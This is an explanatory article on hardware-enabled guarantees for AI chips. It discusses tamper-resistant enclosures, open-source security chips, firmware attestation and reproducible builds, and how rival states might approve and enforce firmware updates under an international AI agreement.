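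However, some of the data GPUs exchange never passes through a NIC. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink instead. So either the enclosure has to surround everything that NVLink connects, or the NIC has to read the GPUs' memory to monitor what they are doing. The readings pass through other components, where a sophisticated attacker might falsify them, and in April 2025 Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked outside devices from reading GPU memory at all.

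The large cloud companies are another obstacle because they have their own network hardware and ways of setting up clusters. Petrie and Aarne expect replacing these would be possible but costly. A third party could probably build the card but would need these companies' cooperation to get it into a major data center.

### Sealing the chip

A flexHEG device doesn't help if its owner can open it and cut the right wire. The simplest protection is a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows inspectors whether somebody has opened it. Seals and round-the-clock cameras are already used to detect tampering with nuclear materials, and data centers usually have cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be broken undetected, but doing this to thousands of seals in one building would be much harder than doing it to one.

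A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts as soon as it detects tampering. One common design has a fine conductive mesh in the walls and continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody drills through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, or sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps all the sensors running when the power is off. When a sensor is triggered, the device can erase its secret keys, which protects data and prevents false attestations. To stop the owner from using the chip afterwards, the device must also destroy the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it or by triggering tiny one-way switches throughout its circuits.

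Another option, which needs no battery, is for the device to derive its secret key from the exact electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so that damaging the wall also destroys the key. But this can take seconds, which may be too slow against some attacks. The chip also has to depend on something that only the key can unlock, such as its firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unlocked copy of that firmware, that copy could work on every chip.

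Heat makes all of this harder for AI chips than for the small security processors that such enclosures usually protect. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues calculated that if a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimeters lost its heat through two centimeters of solid copper, the copper's inner face would be about 42°C hotter than its outer one. The chip would therefore run at about 62°C if the outer face stayed at 20°C. This is tolerable, but solid copper contains no tamper sensors, and keeping its outer face at 20°C would take a very good cooling system. Other ideas are to blow air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, or to seal a loop of liquid inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall.

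AI chips also break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Every repair that involves opening an enclosure is an opportunity to tamper with it. If each enclosure holds one chip, a technician can replace the whole unit instead of opening it. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but it is more likely to contain a broken part, and an attacker who opens it gets many chips at once. The owner could install spare chips inside and leave the enclosure shut when some fail, although this does not suit every kind of network.

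The best enclosures on sale protect cryptographic processors made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken the current versions, though researchers broke an older IBM model. In August 2024 the interim report said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states likely could.

They do not know how much it would cost a state to open each additional chip. This matters because a spy who wants to steal a model might need to open only one device, whereas a government that wants to escape a limit on large training runs might have to open thousands or even millions. If each one took a skilled team a week, the enclosure would not stop the spy but might still hold back the government. Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on hardware mechanisms, is similarly pessimistic about adversaries willing to cheat openly, and thinks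 designers should concentrate on those afraid of being caught.

### The original vision and its revision

Dalrymple's original device would have needed far better protection than this. It was meant to enforce its rules without reporting to anyone, and with no inspections either, nobody would notice a failure. The idea therefore assumed bug-free software and a casing that no one could defeat. The 2025 reports keep the open design and the updates, but under their proposals, owners would send out at least a little information about what their chips have done.

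This retreat was partly due to the limits on what a chip can observe and the need for inspections. Another reason was the promise that no future rule could ever make the chips start reporting. To keep that promise, the designers would need a formal language for writing rules, precise definitions in that language of terms like "backdoor" and "phoning home", and a bottom layer of firmware that rejects any rule matching those definitions. Nobody could update that layer, so it would have to be correct from the start.

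The definitions would be difficult to write. For example, a rule that only requires a chip to get a new licence every month could still be used to force reporting, because the regulator could refuse licences to owners who do not report. The language would have to be rich enough to express rules that nobody has thought of yet, and simple enough for people to work out all their consequences. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely not feasible in early versions. They also doubt that governments with the power to set the rules would choose to limit that power.

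Their other objections are political. States might see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and an agreement based on them could be less stable than one based mainly on verification. In a simple game-theoretic model they describe, both kinds of agreement could hold if three conditions are met. A state that cheats must have at most a 75% chance of winning the race for AI dominance, because the others would find out quickly. The participants must believe that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. They must also value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

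If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as keeping to the agreement. A government that is confident of winning, or thinks the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated, would value cheating more.

The authors recommend almost the reverse of the original mechanism to serve its original purpose. If the aim is a chip that never forces its owner to reveal anything, they think it is best to use the chip only for verification, and perhaps for binding commitments, with no way to force an update. The owner then decides what to prove and to whom, although a government could still compel that decision by law.

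### Cost, timetable and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a third party could develop a working flexHEG system compatible with leading AI chips for $10 million to $100 million. Their plan combines a NIC-based interlock, automatic checks on the compute graph, and an enclosure that is only tamper-evident. They leave open the option of a separate project on enclosures that could withstand an openly hostile state, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether such enclosures are possible.

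| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to study existing chips, and 10–40 to design an open one |
| Recording the compute graph | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks on the graph | 4 person-years for basic guarantees, and 10 or more for advanced ones |

These add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, which is small by chip industry standards, not counting the work of combining the parts and testing them in a real data center. Petrie and Aarne think the main uncertainty is how easily the system would fit modern hardware and workloads at short notice. If it fits easily, they think deployment could come within two to four years.

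Their estimate for integrated hardware is 3.7 to 7.9 years. This includes one to four years for the changes to reach all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, based on Nvidia sales figures from the research group Epoch AI. If growth in computing power slowed, old chips would stay useful for longer and the estimate would rise. They chose 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment because companies planned to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030, and might still be using the same hardware for AI development well after that.

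Funders have publicly offered amounts near or below the bottom of the range. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for the idea, funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the fund said it expected the round to distribute $1 million to $4 million. One of the grants gave $564,000 to the Standards Infrastructure Project at the company Earendil, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Standards Infrastructure Project*.

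A later funding call from Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for several kinds of hardware mechanisms. Longview was also considering a first grant of the same size to set up a dedicated flexHEG organization, which would aim to produce working devices in two to three years. The grant would be enough to hire a founding team, but probably not to finish the devices.

Early prototypes covered only parts of the design. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept was under way, using open-source hardware and software and off-the-shelf components. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They intended the prototype as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements.

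By April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in fine detail. Power use is hard to falsify without physically modifying the hardware, and it can help distinguish types of work, but it does not reveal which data a chip is processing or where the results go. Longview Philanthropy also mentions a working prototype for checking a chip's location. That prototype relied on the server's main processor, so it did not yet have the independence from other hardware that flexHEG is supposed to provide.

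A third-party project that started in December 2026 and took the two to four years that Petrie and Aarne estimate would be ready between late 2028 and late 2030. If a chipmaker began building flexHEG into its own chips at the same time, its older chips without flexHEG would remain useful at the frontier until at least mid-2030, and perhaps until late 2034. Most of the data centers that Petrie and Aarne had in mind will have been built by then, so their chips would need a retrofit or new firmware.

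## Which security chips already have open designs?

Petrie and Aarne name three open roots of trust that a team designing a guarantee processor could learn from or build on: OpenTitan, Caliptra and TROPIC01. They see advantages in nonprofit, open-source designs over the security processors that chip companies develop for themselves, because those companies rush to stay ahead of competitors and their customers can't easily judge whether a chip is secure.

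### Four designs and their products

OpenTitan is the most mature open design. Google developed it with several partners, and the nonprofit lowRISC maintains it. Nuvoton manufactures the first version, a separate security chip called Earl Grey. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale by March 2026, and Google expected to start using it in its data centers later that year. A second version, Darjeeling, is a block that a company can build into a larger chip. The chip company Rivos has it in production, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026).

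OpenTitan also supports "ownership transfer", which lets the chip's owner control its firmware updates without the manufacturer's signature. For flexHEG, the quorum that approves rules would have to hold the role of owner, because a data center operator in that role could install firmware without the rules.

Caliptra would sit closest to an AI chip's circuits. It is a block of logic and firmware that chipmakers can build into data-center processors, including GPUs. It gives the processor an identity, takes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware as it loads, and signs attestations. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia started the project in 2022. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) says these four companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so Nvidia alone could not block a change. Version 2.1 of the logic came out in October 2025.

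The number of products that contain Caliptra is less clear. Axiado offers version 1.0 as an option in its server-management chip. Nvidia is a founder of the project, but a given Nvidia GPU may not contain the block. If one did, its buyer could read the logic that measures the firmware, but the firmware itself and the rest of the GPU could still be secret.

TROPIC01 comes from Tropic Square, a company in Prague. Engineers at Trezor, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, once found a vulnerability in another vendor's security chip, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented them from telling anyone or consulting outside experts. Tropic Square's *Auditable by design* says that this experience led to the company's founding in 2020. TROPIC01 has been on sale since October 2025 inside the Trezor Safe 7, where it protects the PIN, proves that the device is genuine and supplies random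 numbers.

A fourth chip, which Petrie and Aarne do not mention, is the Baochip-1x, by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang. Huang had no budget for a 22-nanometer chip of his own. As he explains in bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, he advised a company called Crossbar on its security chip and in return got to put his own open-source processor in some of the unused space. The first boards for developers left the factory in June 2026, according to bunnie (2026), in *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!*

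### Closed parts in open chips

Tropic Square calls TROPIC01 "auditable, not fully open", and Huang calls his chip "mostly open". The other two designs are also not fully open once someone makes them into chips.

| Part | OpenTitan (Earl Grey) | Caliptra | TROPIC01 | Baochip-1x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic source | Public | Public | Public | Public for everything that computes, but not for the internal bus |
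| Firmware | Public start-up code | Public | Public application and coprocessor code | Public bootloader and operating system |
| Test suites | Public tests, but full verification reports only for members | Public | Public models for testing software that uses the chip | Public simulation tools |
| Analog blocks | Closed | Supplied by each chipmaker | Closed | Closed |
| Memories | Closed | Supplied by each chipmaker | Closed | Crossbar's own storage technology |
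| Foundry cell libraries | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Physical layout | Closed | Each chipmaker's own | Closed | Closed, apart from a picture of the floor plan |

The lower rows are closed mainly because the designers do not own those parts. In RTL code, a designer might specify that a signal should be on when two others are on. Software then picks a "standard cell" to do this, a ready-made drawing of a few transistors, from a library for one factory process. It places the cells and draws the wires between them. The foundry or its partners own the library and provide it under a non-disclosure agreement, so a designer who published the finished layout would also be publishing the library's drawings.

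Analog circuits and memories have a similar problem because they depend on the electrical details of one process. A design for one foundry may not work at another, and most companies license them. Tropic Square's *FAQs* list power supplies, memories and the random-number generator among the licensed parts. Outside partners draw the physical layout, and the Taiwanese foundry UMC makes the chip. Tropic Square also withholds the positions of the sensors that detect lasers and electromagnetic pulses.

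Huang estimates that it could take more than a decade to build an open ecosystem in which a company could make competitive chips without any closed parts. He argues that using partly open chips is better than waiting, because the closed parts of the Baochip are effectively "wires" that should pass data through unchanged, which anyone can test. He admits that testing cannot rule out a backdoor. A bus that copied data correctly for years could still do something else after receiving a secret pattern.

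This defence does not work for a closed random-number generator, because the generator creates the data itself. Suppose its maker built it to encrypt successive whole numbers with a secret key. The output would pass every statistical test for randomness, but the maker could predict all of it. In a flexHEG device, the maker could work out the session keys that protect traffic between AI chips, and perhaps the private key that signs attestations. Inspecting the published logic would not expose this backdoor. Trezor limits its exposure to any one chip by using TROPIC01 alongside a conventional security chip from Infineon. A thief would have to break both chips and the main processor to steal the owner's cryptocurrency.

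The Baochip has another closed part that most buyers would not expect, Crossbar's proprietary Arm processor, because it is made with the same masks as Crossbar's product. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* explains that the manufacturer disables Crossbar's features by setting fuses when it tests the chips. This is common in the industry. But a suspicious government would want proof that the fuses cut off the Arm processor, and the published source does not provide it.

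Some of OpenTitan's closed material is closed by choice. lowRISC reserves integration documents, certification documents and the checklists for sending a design to the foundry for organizations that join the project. Top-tier members also learn about security flaws before fixes are ready. These restrictions are a sensible way to fund the work and protect products already on sale, but they would be awkward in a treaty, because a state outside the project would learn about flaws in its own chips later than a rival's member companies. Nonprofit and public organizations can join for free, on terms they negotiate.

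### What testers have found

OpenTitan's engineers run more than 40,000 tests every night, and Google reports that the tests cover over 90% of the design. That figure is the share of the code and planned functions that the tests have exercised, not the share of bugs they have found. Coverage can help an auditor find a backdoor, because a line of code that waits for a secret number will almost certainly appear on the list of untested lines. But a careful saboteur could avoid this by combining the trigger with a line that runs all the time.

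Tests of the source code also can't show how the silicon behaves under physical attack, which matters a great deal when the chip's owner is the potential attacker. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested this on OpenTitan chips from the engineering and production runs. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how the team etched and milled the packages open and located the sensitive circuits by the faint light they emit. The team then attacked the processor core, the memory and the cryptographic circuits in two ways. Side-channel analysis measures tiny changes in a chip's power use or radiation to work out its secret keys. Fault injection uses a laser or an electromagnetic pulse to cause an error at a chosen moment, much as a voltage glitch does.

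Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several changes that made the design harder to attack. Neither account gives the number of weaknesses found or how long an attack took. The evaluation was also less independent than a rival state would want, since Fraunhofer worked with Google and lowRISC, and lowRISC provided special firmware for the tests. But the project has published its test tools, so another laboratory could buy a Chromebook chip and repeat the attacks. A suspicious government would probably find that more useful than Fraunhofer's assurance.

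Organizers of hardware-security contests such as HACK@DAC have also used OpenTitan, but they planted bugs in copies of the design for teams to find. The scores are therefore better evidence about the teams and their tools than about flaws in the original.

A reader of Huang's blog found what may be a real flaw in the Baochip's masking, a defence against side-channel analysis, just by reading the chip's source. A masked circuit splits each secret bit into two random-looking shares, so that a 1 becomes either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, and an attacker who measures one share learns nothing. The reader pointed out that Crossbar's encryption circuit appears to use an old form of masking that researchers had shown to be insecure by 2005. This form can reveal the secret because signals in a real circuit arrive at slightly different times, so a gate can switch briefly in a way that depends on both shares.

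Huang replied that he had neither designed nor reviewed that circuit and could well believe the criticism. Crossbar later published a response explaining its design choices. By then the factory had made chips, and nobody could change the circuit in them. Huang's software avoids the circuit by encrypting on the open processor and adding dummy operations. An unpaid reader had found a plausible weakness without a laboratory, which he could not have done with a closed chip, but the finding would have been much more useful a year earlier.

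### What a formal proof covers

Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tries, a formal proof covers every possible case, but only for a precisely stated property and under certain assumptions.

Suppose a chip stores the lowest firmware version it may run in a 32-bit counter, and the designers want to prove that the counter never decreases from one clock cycle to the next. A formal verification tool translates the circuit into logical formulas and searches for any reachable state and input that would make the counter decrease. If each update simply adds one, the tool will find that the counter returns to zero after reaching its maximum of 4,294,967,295, and the chip would then accept every old release. A tester who raised the counter a few thousand times would never see this. The designers could make the counter stop at its maximum and run the proof again.

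The proof would still not show whether the start-up code ever reads the counter, because nobody specified that as a property to prove. It would also depend on the memory returning the number that the chip stored there. In TROPIC01 the memory is a closed block, so outsiders would have to trust that it does. And because the proof covers only the RTL code, it would depend on the design software and the foundry turning that code into the right transistors.

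An attacker with a laser can violate a proof's assumptions by flipping a bit in the chip. If the counter holds 12 (1100 in binary), flipping one bit can change it to 8 (1000). The chip would then accept versions 8 to 11, even though the proof is correct. Designers can keep two copies of the counter and prove that any single flipped bit raises an alarm, but that proof assumes that nobody can flip the matching bit in both copies at once. Proofs about masking also depend on their assumptions. If a proof treats each signal as changing once per clock cycle, a circuit it shows to be secure could still leak its key through brief changes within the cycle.

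Aarne and Petrie mention seL4, an operating-system kernel, as another open project that flexHEG might use. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that the code meets its specification, provided that the processor executes it correctly. Petrie and Aarne also note that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security code for the small control processors inside its GPUs. This probably makes the GPUs safer, but outsiders who cannot see the code or the exact properties proved must rely mostly on Nvidia's claims.

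### How far these chips are from a guarantee processor

A guarantee processor has to start securely, refuse old firmware, generate random numbers, sign messages and withstand induced faults, all of which these chips already do well. OpenTitan can already check its firmware with a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, a feature Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to have. TROPIC01 and the Baochip have sensors for voltage glitches, and TROPIC01 also has sensors for lasers and electromagnetic pulses.

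The Baochip falls much further short on computing power. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip. Even 1/192 of the older H100's computing power is about 10 trillion simple operations a second. The Baochip has one processor core running at 350 megahertz and four small ones at 700. If each did one operation per cycle, the total would be about 3 billion a second, less than 1/3,000 of that. The comparison is crude, and Petrie and Aarne say less power could be workable, but the guarantee processor could then recheck only a smaller sample of the AI chip's work.

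Encryption has to run at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, or ideally 1,600 gigabits, to keep up with a fast network card. A circuit that encrypted one 16-byte block per cycle at the Baochip's 350 megahertz would manage 5.6 gigabytes a second, so the chip would need 18 of them to reach the lower rate. Designers of small security chips have had no reason to include so many. Petrie and Aarne would also accept a guarantee processor that securely controls separate encryption hardware. That would be much easier to build, but the separate hardware would handle unencrypted data, and in an existing network card its design would probably be secret.

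The log is also too large for the Baochip's 4 megabytes of permanent storage. If each AI chip adds 10 kilobytes a second to its log, that storage would be full in seven minutes, and 90 days of records would take up about 78 gigabytes. The Baochip can instead write each entry to an ordinary drive and keep only a 32-byte fingerprint, which it updates by hashing the old fingerprint together with the new entry. If the owner later changes or removes an entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint.

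Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 to 40 person-years for an open guarantee processor seems low for a design from scratch. OpenTitan has had more than 275 contributors and took about seven years to develop into a product. Even 20 people working full time for those seven years would amount to 140 person-years. The estimate is more believable for a team that reuses most of OpenTitan and adds what is missing, an approach Petrie and Aarne suggest considering. That team would still have to design the fast encryption and the connection to the AI chip's memory, where existing open chips offer the least help.

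A quicker option would be to put an existing open chip next to a commercial network card. The open chip would hold the keys, sign the receipts and check updates, while the card encrypted the traffic and reported what passed through it. Outsiders could then examine the chip that signs a claim about a training run, but they would have to trust the card's report of the traffic behind that claim.

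## How can an outsider know which firmware a chip runs?

Anyone can read OpenTitan's start-up code online, but that does not show what a particular chip in a rival's data center is running. To find out, an inspector must follow a chain of checks from the published source code to a signed message from the chip. Each check is valid only if certain assumptions hold.

| Check | What success proves | What it assumes |
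|---|---|---|
| The inspector compiles the source and gets the released binary | The release came from this source | The compiler added nothing of its own |
| The inspector computes the binary's hash | Any file with the same hash is the same file | Nobody can make two files with one hash |
| The inspector checks the signatures on the hash | The holders of the approved keys signed this release | They kept their keys secret and reviewed what they signed |
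| The chip repeats the signature check at start-up (secure boot) | The chip is about to run an approved release | The start-up circuits are correct and nobody disturbs them |
| The chip signs the hash of its firmware (attestation) | Something with that chip's key reported this hash just now | The key has never left the chip, and the chip measured the code it really runs |
| The inspector finds the hash in a public log | The release is on public record | Everyone sees the same log |

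The inspector can't watch the secure boot check and has to infer from the attestation that it took place. Even if every assumption holds, someone still has to read the code to judge whether it is harmless.

### Compiling the source again

Two people who compile the same source code usually get slightly different binaries, because the compiler records things like the time, the folder names and the order in which the computer listed the files. An inspector comparing hashes could not tell whether a mismatch came from a timestamp or a backdoor. To make the build reproducible, the developers use a fixed timestamp, sort the files and specify the exact version of every tool.

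Several developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, compile each release on their own computers and publish signed hashes of the results, so users do not have to trust any one of them. Rival states could do the same before approving firmware. They would have to leave the firmware's signatures out when comparing their builds, since only the holders of the private keys can produce those signatures.

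A dishonest developer might instead try to prepare two binaries with the same hash, get the harmless one approved and install the other, but this is not realistic. Petrie and Aarne's sample code for approving updates uses SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs, and finding two files with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Attacking the compiler would be more practical.

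### A backdoor in the compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that reading source code would not reveal. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Someone reading the login program's source would see nothing wrong, but could still find the change in the compiler's source. Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own clean source code. He could then delete both from the source, and every compiler built with the altered one would still inherit the backdoor.

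A reproducible build does not reveal an altered compiler if all the inspectors use it. They all get the same altered firmware, so their hashes match.

The computer scientist David Wheeler published an answer, called diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. It tests a suspect compiler, A, with source code S, using a second compiler, T, from an unrelated developer.

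1. Compile S with T. The result is a new compiler, X.
2. Compile S with X. The result is another compiler, Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will not match A, because T translates source code in its own way. But if A and X are both faithful translations of S, they behave alike and produce identical output from identical input. Compiling S with A gives A again (the inspector should confirm this first), so compiling S with X should give a program, Y, that matches A exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it has instructions that Y lacks, and the two will not match.

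A match shows that compiler A corresponds to its source S, unless compiler T contains a trick that also recognizes S. T can be old and slow, as long as it compiles S correctly. The method suits rival states quite well, because each could use a compiler its own engineers wrote, and a saboteur would have to get the same trick into all of them. Wheeler showed that it works on GCC, a large compiler in everyday use. It does not detect backdoors that are visible in the source, which reviewers still have to find by reading.

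### Apple's public log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, combines attestation with a public log on a large scale. Apple owns the servers and wants to convince its users that they are safe, but under a treaty, a state that owns AI chips may want to fool the inspector.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company records the hashes of all the code in each release in an append-only log, so nobody can remove a release without detection. When a user makes a request, their phone receives a list of available servers. It checks their certificates and attestations, then encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can decrypt it.

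Without the log, Apple could sign altered software for a single server, perhaps under government pressure. The server would attest to that software accurately, and the phone would find a valid signature. The log requires Apple to list the altered release where every researcher can see it.

Logs of this kind usually combine the hashes of their entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash remains that depends on every entry. In a log of a million releases, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular release is included. A dishonest operator could still keep a second log and show it only to a chosen victim, so users or independent observers need to compare the final hashes they were shown.

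A release can be listed before anybody has inspected it. Apple promises to publish each binary within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Phones may therefore accept a release for weeks before outsiders can examine it. The promise still discourages Apple from cheating, because the evidence eventually becomes public. Under a treaty, that evidence could come too late, since a state might complete a large training run in 90 days.

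Researchers get the binaries of the whole system, but source code for only some components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists these components, which Apple provides under a limited-use licence. They include a filter on the records that servers can send out and the code that creates and checks attestations. Outsiders can't compile the whole system and compare hashes, so they have to study the machine code instead. This avoids Thompson's problem, because anything the compiler added is in the binary they are reading. But machine code takes much longer to understand than source code, and a careful reader may still miss a subtle flaw.

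Researchers can also run a release on a Mac with a simulated security processor, and Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run unattested code. The simulation does not test the real servers, whose chip designs are secret. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the process that leads to a certificate for the server's key. Users have to trust that process, because someone with a certificate for a key on an ordinary computer could make that computer appear to run any release in the log. Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking.

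In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, which use Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware the service uses. For components that could leak users' data, attestations come from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, so an attacker would have to subvert more than one. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. The ledger and the independent roots of trust would be useful in a treaty, but Apple alone still decides which software its devices trust, and no rival state would accept one party making that decision.

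### What attestation depends on

A stolen signing key or an altered circuit would defeat attestation, and better firmware can't rule out either. Even an accurate measurement covers only the code the chip loaded. If the firmware has a bug that lets an attacker add instructions to memory later, the chip will keep attesting to the original version. Apple reduces this risk by restricting its servers to a signed list of code that can't change while they are running. It also leaves out the remote shells administrators normally use to send commands to a server.

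In 2025 several groups of researchers published physical attacks on the confidential-computing hardware in server processors. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that it considers such attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations. That position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where an attacker would first have to get into a guarded data center, but with governance firmware the suspected attacker owns the data center and employs its guards.

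Apple plans for skilled attackers with physical access. It defends against them partly by preventing them from steering a chosen person's requests to a server they have compromised. This would not help an inspector, because a state that falsifies its own chips' attestations is not trying to get a particular person's data.

If every chip has its own key, an owner who wants to hide 10,000 chips behind false attestations has to extract 10,000 keys. The manufacturer's certifying key is much more valuable, because whoever holds it can certify keys for chips that do not exist. If the manufacturer is in a rival's territory, a state would have to trust it to guard that key or require certificates from several parties.

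### Who approves an update

Every update has a new hash, so the inspector has to repeat the checks. Reviewers can save time by reading only the lines that changed, but a small change can expose a weakness in code they approved earlier. Petrie and Aarne would also allow updates to change who can approve later ones and how many signatures they need, so a party that missed such a change could lose its say over all later updates.

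In Aarne and Petrie's design, the guarantee processor stores the public keys of n parties and accepts an update only if at least k of them have signed its hash. It ignores signatures from unknown parties and counts each party once. To block an update, n − k + 1 parties must refuse to sign, which is two if four of five signatures are required. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few, because the remaining k parties could still approve the update.

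Major states would probably insist on a veto, because without one the others could, for example, vote to slow down a type of chip that only one state uses much. Aarne and Petrie therefore start from a simple arrangement in which all the approvers must sign, though smaller states might share one approver's position. The drawback is that a new restriction needs the consent of whichever approver is least worried about the risk.

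An approved update still has to be installed. Under a voluntary system, the parties publish the signed update and owners install it when they like. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for a device that only verifies, because its attestation shows which version it used. But if the device has to enforce new rules, an owner could avoid them by not installing the update.

To force an update, the parties could put a minimum version number in the licences that chips need to keep running. A licence with a minimum of 13 would stop any chip still on version 12. Owners could carry licences into a disconnected data center by hand or send them through a data diode, a connection that physically allows data to travel only one way. If licences last three months, an owner can put off an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce that delay but take more work. If licences count clock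 cycles instead of days, owners could also leave chips idle to save up their allowance.

States could also rely on attestation and the threat of retaliation to keep everyone's firmware up to date. Aarne and Petrie point out that one state might then quietly wait until the others had installed a new restriction, and become the only one still able to violate it.

### An urgent security patch

Suppose three states, A, B and C, must all sign each update. Version 12 expires on March 31. On March 20 a researcher reports a flaw that lets owners understate the size of a training run, and the developers quickly publish a corrected version 13. A and B compile it, review the changes and sign on March 25. C has fewer reviewers and worries that someone could have hidden something in a rushed patch, so it expects to finish on April 20.

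If C waits and nobody makes an exception, every device locks on March 31, including C's own. If C signs early, it will run code it has not checked, and its audit of version 12 will no longer apply.

Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. A and B could extend version 12 to April 30, which would keep the data centers running while C finished. But the flaw would stay unpatched for at least a month after the report. All three governments could exploit it during that time, since the patch shows where it is.

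If any two states could approve urgent patches, the flaw would be fixed on March 25, but A and B could also install almost anything on C's chips by calling it urgent. A narrower exception might work better. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a setting within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than changing the whole firmware. If version 12 had a setting for the maximum size of a training run, A and B could lower it until C finished its review. C would lose some freedom for a few weeks but would not have to run code it had not reviewed. This helps only if the designers provided a suitable setting in advance and the flaw does not also let owners bypass it.

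A party could also abuse extensions if a single signature were enough to grant one. C could sign version 13 on April 20 and secretly extend version 12 for chips in an undeclared data center. Those chips could not detect that version 13 existed, and rollback protection would not stop them from running version 12 because they had never installed version 13. A and B could demand attestations from all of C's chips, but C might claim that some had been lost in transit.

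One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, but two of the three states could then refuse to sign and demand concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and rejects conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

### Can today's rules limit tomorrow's?

An owner who accepts the current rules may still worry about what the approvers will demand in five years. One protection is a baseline ruleset, which a chip falls back on if its firmware expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline might permit any computation on a small cluster with a slow outside connection, and workloads the authorities have permanently approved, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. States might then be more willing to give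 up their vetoes, because a state that lost a vote could keep its chips on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

Deciding how much the baseline should allow is also hard, because a generous one makes new rules easy to avoid and a very strict one is hardly better than none. No one can force owners to patch the baseline, either. If version 12 had been the baseline in the example, uncooperative owners could have exploited its flaw indefinitely. Permanently approving an AI model carries a similar risk, because people may discover dangerous uses for it years later.

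Another protection is a ratchet, under which rules can become looser but never stricter. The easiest way to create one is to leave out forced updates, since owners will then install only updates that benefit them. A ratchet prevents the approvers from adding a duty to report later, but also from starting with light rules and tightening them as evidence of danger appears. Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet being useful after a serious AI incident, when states might ban all workloads above a moderate size and then gradually add exceptions. But better algorithms could eventually make workloads below the limit dangerous, and the ratchet would stop anyone from lowering that limit.

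The most ambitious option is the permanent layer of firmware in Dalrymple's original concept, which would reject forbidden kinds of update. States would want it to reject rules that favor some states over others, but fairness may be even harder to define than "phoning home". For example, a limit on chips with more than a certain amount of memory could formally apply to every state but affect only one in practice.

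Rice's theorem, which Petrie and Aarne mention in connection with checking AI workloads, implies that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it will ever behave in a given way. The permanent layer therefore couldn't reliably reject every update that would phone home while accepting all the others. It would have to reject some harmless updates or require the developers to supply a proof with each one. This adds to the reasons Petrie and colleagues give for doubting that early devices could restrict future updates.

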